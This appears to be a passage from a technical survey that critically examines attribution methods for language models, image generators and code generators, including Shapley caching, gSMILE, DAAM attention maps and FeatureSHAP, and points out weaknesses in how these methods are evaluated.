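The sliding window violates efficiency, the requirement that attributions add up to the total payoff, because it changes the underlying cooperative game. In Naudot and colleagues' counterexample, four features share a payoff of 2, but the sliding-window attributions add up to 1.25 in their proof and to 3.25 if one follows their algorithm step by step.

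The standard version breaks efficiency because the Shapley formula relies on cancellation. With two sentences,

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(1)-v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(1,2)-v(2)\big], \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[v(2)-v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(1,2)-v(1)\big]$$

The value $v(1)$ raises $\phi_1$ and lowers $\phi_2$ by the same amount, so it cancels in their sum. If $v(1)$ is estimated in a separate run for each attribution, the two estimates may differ and no longer cancel.

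Suppose the score is always 1 when both sentences are present and always 0 when neither or only the second is present. When only the first is present, the score is 1 or 0 with equal probability.

| Version | Run or runs with only sentence 1 | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1, then 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard | 0, then 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cached | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
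| Cached | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Using the average score | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

### Does caching explain the model?

Caching makes the total correct in both cases. One cached explanation gives all the credit to the first sentence, and the other splits it equally. Each explains its own set of draws exactly, but neither matches the explanation for the model's average behaviour. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make a model seem less random than it is.

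The dummy axiom guarantees less than the table suggests. It ensures that a feature gets zero attribution only if adding the feature never changes the observed score. In the bridge example, the irrelevant sentence doesn't change the probabilities, but the prompts with and without it are cached separately, so their cached outputs can differ. If that sentence were the only feature, and "closed" scored 1 and "open" scored 0, it would get an attribution of 1 or −1 in 32% of cached explanations, even though all three axioms would hold in every one.

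Averaging several runs per subset brings the explanation closer to the model's typical behaviour. Naudot and colleagues point out that this doesn't restore efficiency if the software draws new runs each time a subset appears in the formula. If an analyst caches the averages instead, the axioms hold for the cached averages, which approach the expected scores as the number of runs grows. In the two-sentence example, 100 runs per subset would give the first sentence an attribution of 0.75 with a standard error of 0.025. This takes 100 times as many runs as caching one run per subset.

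An average can still hide important variation. A sentence that reverses the answer in half of all runs may get the same attribution as one that always changes it slightly. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) treats each Shapley value as a random variable with a mean and a variance. Applying this to the cached version in the table gives the first sentence a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so a single explanation may be far from typical.

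Naudot and colleagues also compared the versions on GPT-4.1-mini. They gave it lists of symptoms, asked for the most likely disease, and used embedding similarity as the scalarizer. Cached attributions stayed closest to the standard ones as the number of symptoms varied, while deleting one symptom at a time gave less stable results. However, the standard attributions also came from random draws, so without knowing how closely two standard runs agree, we can't tell how much of the remaining difference comes from the shortcuts and how much from sampling.

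### Learning a surrogate from past answers

All these methods run the model many times for each explanation. A method published in August 2026 moves most of that computation into training. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, collect 20,000 of a model's responses and train a surrogate to give each pair of prompt and response an energy, a number that is lower when the two fit together better. They train it by comparing real pairs with false ones, such as the same prompt with a human's answer or part of a prompt with part of an unrelated response.

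They then train a second network, the interpreter, to choose the prompt sentences that explain a chosen response sentence $y_T$. It gives each prompt sentence a weight $m_i$ between 0 and 1 and minimises

$$E(x_{\text{chosen}}, y_T) - E(x_{\text{rest}}, y_T) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

The chosen sentences should fit the response well, and the remaining sentences should fit it badly. The last term discourages choosing too many sentences. Once trained, the interpreter can explain a new response without running the language model again.

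The surrogate mostly learns which sentences tend to go together, and the researchers call their method observational rather than causal. If a model copies a date of birth from one sentence while another gives the person's age, both sentences fit the response, although only one may have affected it. Including some runs with sentences removed in the training would help to tell them apart, but the researchers treat this step as optional.

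### Comparison with sentence-level LIME

Rezaee and colleagues tested the interpreter on WikiBio, where a language model writes a short biography from a list of facts. They compared it with a version of LIME that deletes whole sentences and uses BERTScore as its scalarizer. They didn't use embedding similarity as the scalarizer because LIME would then have had an unfair advantage in the evaluation, which used the same measure. BERTScore only partly solves this problem because it also compares embeddings, though of tokens rather than sentences.

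The faithfulness test runs the model with only the chosen sentences, then with only the others. Each time, it measures how well the original statement is preserved, using entailment, embedding similarity and log probability. The table gives the difference between the two results, and higher is better.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: entailment | Llama-3.1-8B: embedding | Llama-3.1-8B: log probability | Gemma-2-9B: entailment | Gemma-2-9B: embedding | Gemma-2-9B: log probability |
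|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based interpreter | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 | 0.228 | 0.023 | 0.204 |
| Sentence-level LIME | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 | 0.250 | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Matching words in prompt and response | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 | 0.180 | 0.247 | 0.725 |
| Asking the model itself | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 | 0.289 | −0.065 | 0.014 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 | −0.283 | −0.152 | −0.130 |

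LIME beat the energy-based interpreter on every measure for both models. Rezaee and colleagues attribute LIME's lead on embedding similarity and log probability to overlapping words. Word overlap doesn't explain its smaller lead on entailment, which they consider the best of the three measures.

The other rankings also depend on the measure. Simple word matching ranks first by log probability for both models, but below the interpreter by entailment. Gemma's own account of which sentences mattered ranks first in its column by entailment, but below most other explanations by the other two measures.

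The test also favours explanations that choose more sentences. An explanation that chose the whole prompt would get a perfect score of 1 by log probability, because the statement would keep its full probability with the chosen sentences and drop to its probability under an empty prompt without them. The interpreter's training penalises long selections, so some of LIME's lead may come from choosing more sentences. Comparing the methods with the same number of sentences would show whether it does.

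The interpreter's main advantage is that it takes fewer runs than LIME when there are many prompts to explain. LIME used 1,000 runs per prompt, so 20 prompts would take as many runs as the 20,000 needed to train the interpreter. But LIME may not need that many. At C-LIME's rate of ten runs per part, a typical WikiBio prompt of 15 sentences would take 150 runs, and LIME would reach 20,000 only after about 133 prompts. An engineer would also have to retrain the interpreter for each new model or task.

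## Image generation and editing from a prompt

When an analyst deletes a word from an image generator's prompt, the generator produces a second picture. The analyst then needs a scalarizer to turn the difference between the two pictures into a number.

A diffusion model starts from an image of random noise and removes the noise in small steps until a picture remains. At each step, a neural network uses the prompt to estimate what noise to remove. According to *Diffusion Probe* (2026), early steps mostly determine the layout and later steps the details. An editing model receives a photograph to change as well as a prompt.

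The random seed, a number that determines the starting noise, also affects the result. With the same prompt, changing the seed might move a dog from the left side of a beach to the right. An analyst who changes both the seed and the prompt can't tell which one changed the picture.

### How gSMILE ranks the words of a prompt

Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, fits a surrogate to distances between images. The method, gSMILE, has five steps.

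1. Generate a reference image from the full prompt.
2. Delete random subsets of words and generate an image from each shortened prompt. An editing model gets the same photograph every time.
3. Convert each image to a list of features with DINOv2, a network that learned from unlabelled images, and measure its distance $\Delta_j$ from the reference.
4. Give each shortened prompt a weight $w_j$ that is higher the closer it is in meaning to the full prompt.
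5. Fit a weighted linear surrogate to the distances, as LIME does with class scores.

If the image's distance from the reference is 0.2 with "snowing" in the prompt and 0.9 without it, the word's coefficient is −0.7. An important word gets a negative coefficient because including it keeps the image close to the reference.

gSMILE extends SMILE, a variant of LIME that Aslansefat, Hashemian and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black boxes with a SMILE*, built for classifiers. In SMILE the distance only sets the weights, and the surrogate still predicts the classifier's output. In an attack of the kind that Slack and colleagues devised, the irrelevant feature received 32% of the total attribution with SMILE, 25% with SHAP and 99.6% with LIME. Dehghani cites this robustness as a reason to build on SMILE, but it may not carry over to gSMILE, where the distance has become the target function.

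### What the distance measures

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the values in one set must move to become the other set. For single numbers it equals the area between two curves:

$$W = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} |F_1(x) - F_2(x)|\,dx$$

where $F_1(x)$ and $F_2(x)$ are the shares of each set at or below $x$. The distance between {0, 2} and {1, 3} is 1, because each value moves by 1.

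Dehghani reports using the Wasserstein distance on the DINOv2 features, but *Mapping the Mind of an Instruction-based Image Editing using SMILE* (2024), an earlier paper on the same experiments, gives a formula that compares the features position by position. The two distances can differ. If the first feature measures snow and the second measures cars, a snowy scene without cars is (1, 0) and a snowless street with cars is (0, 1). The position-by-position distance between them is 1, but the Wasserstein distance between their sets of values is 0 because each set contains one 0 and one 1. Comparing by position makes more sense here, but results obtained that way would not be evidence that the Wasserstein distance works.

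gSMILE also discards any shortened prompt whose distance from the reference isn't statistically significant. This could remove useful data, because an image that barely changes is evidence that the missing words didn't matter. If the distance were 0 whenever "snowing" was present and 1 whenever it was absent, this rule would discard every prompt that contained the word. The remaining prompts would all lack it, so the surrogate couldn't estimate its effect.

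### Results for three image editors

Dehghani measured fidelity with a weighted version of R²:

$$R_w^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j w_j(\Delta_j - \hat\Delta_j)^2}{\sum_j w_j(\Delta_j - \bar\Delta_w)^2}$$

where $\hat\Delta_j$ is the surrogate's prediction and $\bar\Delta_w$ is the weighted average distance. The fidelity figures below come from 64 shortened versions of the prompt "Transform the weather to make it snowing". The adjusted figure corrects for the number of words.

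| Editor | Weighted R² | Adjusted | Keyword AUC | Stability | Standard deviation of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct-Pix2Pix | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.127 |
| Img2Img-Turbo | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.008 |
| Diffusers-Inpaint | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.078 |

The last column measures consistency over 1,000 repeated runs. The thesis appears to swap the variance and standard deviation for Diffusers-Inpaint, and the table corrects this.

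The surrogate was fitted and tested on the same prompts, which inflates R². With seven words and 64 prompts, a surrogate fitted to pure noise would reach an R² of about 7/63, or 0.11. The 0.13 for Diffusers-Inpaint is therefore close to the value expected if the words had no linear effect on the distance. Dehghani attributes the low figure to the editor's poor performance, but a surrogate can fit a bad editor well if the editor responds to the words in a regular way.

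For Instruct-Pix2Pix, R² fell from 0.78 with 32 prompts to 0.51 with 256. Seven words have only 128 subsets, so the largest run must have repeated some prompts. R² for Img2Img-Turbo varied between 0.39 and 0.62 without a clear trend.

The keyword AUC measures how well the coefficients rank the words Dehghani had marked as important above the others, so it mainly measures plausibility.

Stability is the overlap between two sets of words, one from the original prompt and one from the same prompt with "###" added. All three editors scored 0.85, even the one whose surrogate explained almost nothing, possibly because the sets included every word with a nonzero coefficient. Adding one symbol to a six-word prompt would then give 6/7, or 0.86, whatever the coefficients were.

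### A better fit can mean an easier target

Dehghani also compared distances on Instruct-Pix2Pix, using 30 shortened prompts. The distance between prompts sets the weights, and the distance between images is the target function.

| Distance between prompts | Distance between images | Weighted R² | Weighted squared error | Unweighted squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Cosine | 0.76 | 0.049 | 0.231 |
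| Cosine | Wasserstein | 0.86 | 0.002 | 0.115 |
| Wasserstein | Cosine | 0.86 | 0.002 | 0.115 |
| Wasserstein | Wasserstein | 0.95 | 0.013 | 0.524 |

Bayesian ridge regression, another linear surrogate, also reached 0.95 for both with the Wasserstein distance. Dehghani concludes that the Wasserstein distance with weighted linear regression generally gave "the most faithful approximations of model behaviour".

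The two middle rows of the table have different target functions but nearly identical errors, so they may come from the same run. In the bottom row, the squared error is 41 times larger when every prompt counts equally. The R² of 0.95 therefore mostly measures the fit on prompts close to the original, and the surrogate does much worse on the rest.

The larger problem is that changing the image distance changes what the surrogate must predict. Consider a distance that is 0 for images that match pixel for pixel and 1 for all others. Nearly any change to the prompt alters some pixel, so suppose every distance is 1. A surrogate with an intercept of 1 and no other coefficients then has zero error, but it can't rank the prompt's words. R² would reveal the problem in this case, because it is undefined when the target never varies.

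R² does not show when the distance used to compare images is too coarse. If a prompt asks for a snowy night, a detailed distance captures both snow and darkness, while a coarse one compares only average brightness, which in this example depends entirely on the word "night".

| Words kept | Detailed distance | Surrogate's prediction | Brightness distance | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
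| Both | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only "snowy" | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only "night" | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 8 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

With equal weights, the surrogate for the detailed distance has a coefficient of −4 for both "snowy" and "night", and an R² of 0.89. The surrogate for brightness has coefficients of 0 for "snowy" and −5 for "night", and an R² of 1. An analyst who chose the distance with the better fit would report that "snowy" had no effect, although deleting the word removes all the snow from the image.

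Both surrogates are faithful enough to their own targets, so a low R² is still a good reason to distrust a set of coefficients, but it can't show which target was worth explaining. *Interpretable Model Summaries Using the Wasserstein Distance* (Dunipace and Trippa, 2020) avoids this problem by using the distance instead to measure the gap between a surrogate's predictions and the original model's. The model's predictions stay fixed, so a smaller gap means a closer imitation.

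### Choosing a distance on other grounds

An analyst should choose a distance before fitting any surrogate, and can base that choice on human judgement. *EditCLIP* (Wang, 2025) represents an edit by comparing the images before and after it, and reports closer agreement with human judgements than earlier measures based on CLIP. *What Changed?* (Baraldi, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that detects what an edit changed and evaluates the result, and also reports a strong correlation with human judgement. Neither result depends on how well a linear surrogate fits.

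An image distance that agrees with human judgement in general isn't enough if the analyst has a specific question. Someone who wants to know which words produced the snow could collect pairs of images with and without snow, then check that the distance separates them and ignores changes in the cars. Dehghani reasonably argues for DINOv2 because it captures content as well as colour and pixel structure, but a test of this kind would show whether it captures the content the analyst is asking about.

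### One seed or many

Even with a good distance measure, an analyst must still choose which images to compare. Suppose the analyst deletes "walking" from a prompt for a dog walking on a beach and measures only whether the dog moves to the other side. Each row uses the same seed for both prompts.

| Seed | Full prompt | Without "walking" | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | right | 1 |
| 2 | right | left | 1 |
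| 3 | left | left | 0 |
| 4 | right | right | 0 |

With the seed fixed at 1, the word has an effect of 1, which correctly describes how it moved the dog in that picture. Averaging over the four seeds gives 0.5, the typical change to a picture. But each prompt puts the dog on the left twice and on the right twice, so the word makes neither side more likely, and the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of images is 0.

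A designer who wants to adjust one picture needs the explanation made with a fixed seed. Someone checking whether a job title changes the gender of the people a model draws needs to compare the sets of images. Using an unrelated seed for each image would serve neither purpose well, because it adds random differences, as sampling does with text.

Dehghani's formula defines the distance between two distributions of outputs, which means comparing sets of outputs, but the image procedure generates only one picture per prompt and gives no rule for the seed. Explaining one Instruct-Pix2Pix edit with 60 shortened prompts took gSMILE about 20 minutes, so using 20 seeds would take nearly seven hours.

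### Where a word acts in the image

gSMILE gives each word one score for the whole image, so it can't show whether a word changed the right part. Mun (2025), in *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion based Image Editing*, describes how edits meant for one object often spill over to others. If "red" colours both a car and the road, a distance over the whole image combines the two effects.

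Cross-attention maps offer a view of location, provided that the analyst has access to the model's internals. In many diffusion models, cross-attention layers bring information from the prompt into the image. Each layer has several heads, and each head computes

$$M = \mathrm{softmax}\big(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d}\big)$$

where $Q$ comes from the partly denoised image, $K$ from the words, and $d$ is the length of the vectors compared. At each position in the image, the weights for all the words add up to 1. DAAM, which Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *What the DAAM*, enlarges these maps to the same size and averages them over heads and steps to give one heatmap per word. They checked whether the heatmaps for nouns covered the right objects and asked people to rate the heatmaps for all kinds of words.

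Park, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, average only the attention heads most relevant to a concept. They generated 100 pictures of animals with Stable Diffusion v1.4 and measured the overlap between each heatmap and the animal's outline, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging 30 heads scored 0.777 at the best threshold, compared with 0.754 for DAAM, which averages all 128. But the researchers chose 30 using the same benchmark, and at that threshold both 20 heads (0.700) and 40 heads (0.741) did worse than DAAM.

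Their method was more informative for a prompt about a mouse and other office objects on a desk, for which the model drew both an animal and a computer mouse. Heads associated with animals highlighted only the animal and heads associated with electronics highlighted only the computer mouse, while DAAM highlighted both.

These tests measure localisation, not how much the attention affects the image. A word with high attention can have a small effect, because a head multiplies each attention weight by a second vector computed from the word, called its value. A word with a weight of 0.8 and a value of magnitude 0.1 contributes 0.08, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a value of magnitude 2 contributes 0.4. *Diffusion Probe* found that scattered early attention maps accompany failed images, but this is also a correlation.

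Changing the attention and generating the image again gives better evidence. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested a model that draws shapes in specified positions. Removing one head's attention to the words for spatial relations lowered the share of correct relations from 67% to 33%. Removing another head's attention to the object words lowered the share of correct shapes from 90% to 76%. Removing other heads had little effect in either test. If the heads in large image generators are similarly specialised, averaging over all of them could hide the few that matter.

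*Divide-and-Denoise* (2026) explains that substituting whole maps from another model can also change the picture. Both kinds of intervention show that cross-attention affects the output, but neither tests whether DAAM's heatmap for a word shows where that word acts. To test that, a researcher could fix the seed, block attention to "snow" only inside the highlighted area, and see whether the snow disappears there. If the heatmap is right, blocking it in an equally large area outside the highlight should change much less. Some snow might survive inside the highlight even if the heatmap is right, because the text encoder mixes information between words, and the vector for "mountain" in "snowy mountain" may already carry some of the meaning of "snowy".

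## Program code: matching the text or matching what the program does

Generated code offers a check that prose and images lack, because an analyst can run it. If deleting a sentence from a prompt leads to a different program, the analyst can give both programs the same inputs and compare the results. Let $r$ be the original program, $x'$ the altered prompt and $r'$ the program the model writes for it. There are then at least four target functions to choose from:

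- Probability: how likely the model is to write exactly $r$ when given $x'$, the number that ContextCite uses.
- Similarity of text: how closely $r'$ resembles $r$. BLEU counts shared runs of words, and CodeBLEU also compares syntax and the flow of data between variables.
- Pass or fail: 1 if $r'$ passes every test written for the task, otherwise 0.
- Equivalence of behaviour: the share of a set of inputs $Z$ on which both programs return the same result,

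$$E(r, r') = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z}\mathbb{1}\{r'(z) = r(z)\}$$

### Two ways to add up a list

Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function that computes an account's balance from a list of payments. One sentence forbids built-in functions, and another explains that payments are money coming in. The model writes a loop:

```python
def balance(xs):
    t = 0
    for x in xs:
        t += x
    return t
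```

Without the ban on built-in functions, the model replaces the body with `return sum(xs)`, which is also correct. Without the sentence about direction, it writes `-=` instead of `+=`, which changes one character and gives every balance the wrong sign. The probabilities in the table are illustrative. Overlap is the F1 score for the words and symbols that the two function bodies share.

| Sentence deleted | New program | Probability of the original | Overlap with the original | Passes the tests | Same results as the original |
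|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Loop | 0.60 | 1 | Yes | 100% |
| Ban on built-in functions | Built-in sum | 0.03 | 0.22 | Yes | 100% |
| Direction of payments | Loop with wrong sign | 0.40 | 0.92 | No | 0% |

The ban matters far more than the direction when judged by probability or overlap, but only the direction matters when judged by tests or behaviour. As in the bridge example, the right measure depends on the question. The text measures show whether the model follows house style, but finding out why the balance came out right requires running the code.

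### What tests miss

Tests cover only the inputs their author thought of. If the tests for the balance function were an empty list and the list [5, −5], the version with the wrong sign would pass both, because the correct balance is 0 for both. Checking equivalence is also limited, because nobody can try every list and no general procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they always behave alike.

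Inputs for an equivalence check are easier to produce than tests, though, because the original program supplies the expected results. A language model could write the inputs. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025), which groups programs by what they do, uses GPT-4o to write its test inputs.

The analyst still has to say which differences count. Since version 3.12, Python's built-in sum has compensated for rounding errors, so using it to add ten copies of 0.1 gives 1.0, while adding them in a loop gives 0.9999999999999999. The two programs are equivalent for whole numbers but can give slightly different results for decimals.

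Pass/fail and equivalence also give different results when the original program is wrong. If deleting a sentence replaces one bug with another, the program fails both times, so the sentence gets no credit under pass/fail, but equivalence would detect the change. Neither target explains why the model wrote a loop, since the ban on built-in functions scores zero on both.

### How many programs a pass rate takes

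A model that samples its output may pass the tests on one run and fail them on the next, so the number to explain is a pass rate. With a true rate of $p$ and $n$ programs, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Near 50%, ten programs give a standard error of 16 percentage points. A comparison of two prompts combines the errors of both:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n} + \frac{0.25}{n}} = 0.05 \quad\text{when } n = 200$$

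It therefore takes about 200 programs per prompt to measure the difference to within a standard error of 5 points.

That may still be too few. In *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation* (2024), GPT-4o's pass rate was 47.1% with the worst combination of prompting techniques and only about 10 percentage points higher with the best. An analyst would need about 390 programs per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the usual 5% significance level.

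A linear surrogate needs fewer samples. Testing eight parts of a prompt one at a time, with 200 programs for each shortened prompt and 200 for the full one, takes 1,800 programs. If the analyst instead keeps each part with probability one half, 400 programs are enough to estimate all eight coefficients, because each part is in the prompt for about 200 of them and missing for the rest. But this measures effects in prompts that lack about half their content, and the programs generated from those prompts may rarely pass.

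Many benchmarks report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ generated programs passes the tests. A large $k$ can hide a drop in the pass rate for single programs. If a deletion lowers that rate from 50% to 30%, pass@10 falls only from 99.9% to 97.2%.

### Instructions that change the work but not the score

Coding agents are language models that edit files and run commands on their own. Developers often give them a context file, such as AGENTS.md, with standing instructions about a project. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) varied how two agents, Claude Code and Codex, received these instructions on 17 real tasks. Across 288 runs, Khatri found no measurable effect on correctness, but could only rule out effects larger than 10 to 15 points. Khatri also inspected the failures and found that the agents mostly went wrong in designing and connecting the code, which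 a context file couldn't have fixed. Adding the real file never turned a near miss into a pass.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested four agents and also found no significant change in success rates, whether a developer or a language model had written the file. But the agents generally followed the file's instructions, ran more tests, explored more of the project and took more steps. An attribution based on pass/fail would correctly give the file a score near zero for its effect on success, but that score would be badly misleading as a measure of how the file changed the agents' behavior.

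A null result is ambiguous even as evidence about success. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the average effect may be small, helpful and harmful effects may cancel across tasks, or the experiment may be too imprecise to detect the effect.

### Comparing a model's attention with a programmer's

Most studies that attribute generated code to its prompt use the program's text without running it. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked whether models rely on the words that people consider important, in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers When Generating Code?* Two programmers marked the essential words in 1,138 short Python tasks, about 7 of the 30 words in each. The researchers then used 12 attribution methods to rank the words by their importance to six models.

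One method, BERT masking, replaces a word in the prompt with a likely substitute, has the model write the program again, and compares the two programs with BLEU, which measures text overlap. Every task came with tests, but Kou and colleagues used them only to measure how often each model succeeded. A word would therefore count as important if replacing it made the model use a built-in sum instead of a loop, even if both programs gave the same result.

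The table compares each model's ten highest-ranked words with the programmers' choices.

| Model | Tasks solved | Agreement (F1), BERT masking | Agreement (F1), SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67% | 46.0% | 42.9% |
| CodeGen-2.7B | 23.7% | 52.0% | 41.1% |
| InCoder-1.3B | 15.2% | 50.8% | 41.8% |
| GPT-J-6B | 11.6% | 51.0% | 41.7% |
| PolyCoder-2.7B | 5.6% | 51.0% | 42.0% |
| CodeParrot-1.5B | 3.6% | 52.3% | 40.9% |

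Kou and colleagues suggest that very large models such as GPT-4 may have developed a reasoning strategy unlike that of programmers, because GPT-4 agreed with programmers least under BERT masking. Under SHAP it agreed with them most, although the differences are small. CodeParrot, which solved the fewest tasks, ranked first in agreement under BERT masking and last under SHAP. The evidence that GPT-4 is unusual therefore depends on the attribution method, and agreement with people measures only plausibility.

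Kou and colleagues also examined 211 incorrect programs, 172 from CodeGen and 39 from GPT-4. They judged that attention patterns explained 57 of the errors, 54 by CodeGen and 3 by GPT-4. In one case, the task was to match an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s. CodeGen's program required at least one "b", and none of the model's most important words came from the phrase "followed by zero or more".

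I would discount that total of 57, if only because in 25 of the cases the model attended to the right word but wrote the wrong code for it.

That leaves 32 of the 211 errors, or 15%, in which the model seems to have overlooked something. Kou and colleagues didn't check how often correct programs show the same pattern. A more direct test would be to emphasise the overlooked phrase and see whether the model then writes a correct program.

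### Bugs and clones

Palacio, Velasco and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models*, explain a model's average performance on a body of code rather than its performance on a single program. They mainly try to explain cross-entropy, the average negative log probability the model gives to each token of existing code. They trained small models on Java and asked which properties of the code affect cross-entropy.

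Their results resemble the two deletions in the balance example. Some pairs of methods do the same thing but differ in details such as names, layout and comments. The more edits it took to turn one into the other, the more their cross-entropies tended to differ, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.60 across three models. Probability therefore varied with differences that don't affect what the code does.

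The result for bugs was the opposite. Across 64,722 methods, the cross-entropies of buggy and repaired code looked clearly different for two of the three models, but after adjusting for confounders such as code length, Palacio and colleagues estimated an effect of at most 0.0003. They conclude that bugs don't explain the models' performance. This finding is about the code's text, and an average over tokens could easily miss a bug like the loop's wrong sign, which changes only one of 13 tokens.

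Palacio and colleagues consider an explanation trustworthy if it is a causal estimate that passes checks such as adding a random confounder or replacing the real change with a placebo. Their estimate for bugs passed, but the placebo check is weak here because a placebo should have no effect and the estimated effect was already almost zero. Their estimates for removing comments failed the checks.

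### The smallest context that preserves a token

Khati, Velasco and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, attribute each token to the code and text before it. Their method, CodeQ, starts with an empty context and repeatedly adds the earlier token that most raises the probability of the token being explained, until the model predicts that token again. It then groups the selected tokens into categories such as loops, punctuation and identifiers.

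Khati and colleagues call these explanations faithful by design because the selected tokens are enough to preserve the prediction. But tokens can be sufficient without being the ones the model used. If a variable's name appears four times, any one occurrence might be enough. The explanations also describe a modified model, since the researchers first fine-tuned the original to cope with missing tokens.

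Researchers applied CodeQ to codeparrot-small, a 110-million-parameter model, and concluded that it relies more on shallow syntax than on program logic. In one set of prompts, structural tokens appeared in explanations about 69,000 times per trial, and loop tokens appeared 261 times. But these are raw counts, and loop keywords are rare in most code. Dividing each count by how often that category occurs would show whether the model neglects loop tokens.

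Khati and colleagues also report that grouping tokens into categories roughly halved the explanations' entropy, a measure of their unpredictability. Merging outcomes cannot raise entropy, so even arbitrary categories could produce a drop.

In a survey of 37 people, the tokens that participants considered responsible for the model's output overlapped little with those CodeQ chose. The overlap, measured as shared tokens divided by all tokens that either chose, was 0.074 for code completion and 0.306 for test generation. This comparison also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

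### Dividing credit among the parts of a prompt

Developers think about requirements more than single tokens, so Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, split a prompt into meaningful segments. Their method, FeatureSHAP, removes some of the segments, scores each new program by its CodeBLEU similarity to the original, and uses Shapley values to divide the credit among the segments. They tested it on GPT-4.1-nano and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for programming.

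To check faithfulness, they inserted an irrelevant sentence, such as one about zebras navigating caves, and kept only the cases where the program stayed exactly the same. A faithful explanation should then give the sentence no credit. On code generation, the sentence received 1% to 3% of the credit on average, compared with 16% to 18% when they assigned credit at random.

The harder version inserted a segment from another programming task. The baseline here was GPT-5-mini, which estimated each segment's importance from the prompt and the program.

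| Model explained | Credit to the irrelevant segment, FeatureSHAP | Credit to the irrelevant segment, GPT-5-mini's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 2.5% | 1.4% |

GPT-5-mini did nearly as well without running the model it was explaining, so a good score is weak evidence of faithfulness. The test also doesn't measure how a method ranks the segments that matter. A method that gave all the credit to the longest segment would usually pass, because the inserted text is about average length.

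It is also unclear how Vitale and colleagues calculated the scores. They report computing exact Shapley values, but also setting the sampling ratio to 0. If that setting means removing only one segment at a time, the irrelevant segment would score close to zero almost automatically, because they had kept only cases where it made no difference.

They also asked 37 people to rate six explanations, and the median ratings for faithfulness and usefulness were both 4 out of 5. Like the ratings in the MExGen study, these measure plausibility.

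Other recent work also scores the text. *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales* (2026) removes words from a building regulation one at a time and measures the model's confidence in one fixed Python script. *RepoShapley* (Huo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) scores existing code that a tool retrieves to help a model complete a file. Some pieces of code help only in combination and others conflict, so the method computes exact Shapley values in a simple surrogate of these interactions, then checks the most promising combinations on the model itself. It aims to improve completions, but checking a surrogate's conclusions on the original model would be just as useful for explanations.

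Vitale and colleagues argue that they don't need to run tests, because an explanation of a program doesn't depend on whether the program is correct. That is a good reason not to use pass/fail, but programs can still be compared by what they do. They also acknowledge that CodeBLEU may not fully capture behavioural equivalence. With FeatureSHAP, an analyst could replace CodeBLEU with the share of inputs on which the programs give the same result. For the balance function, that would move the credit from the ban on built-in functions to the sentence about the direction of payments.
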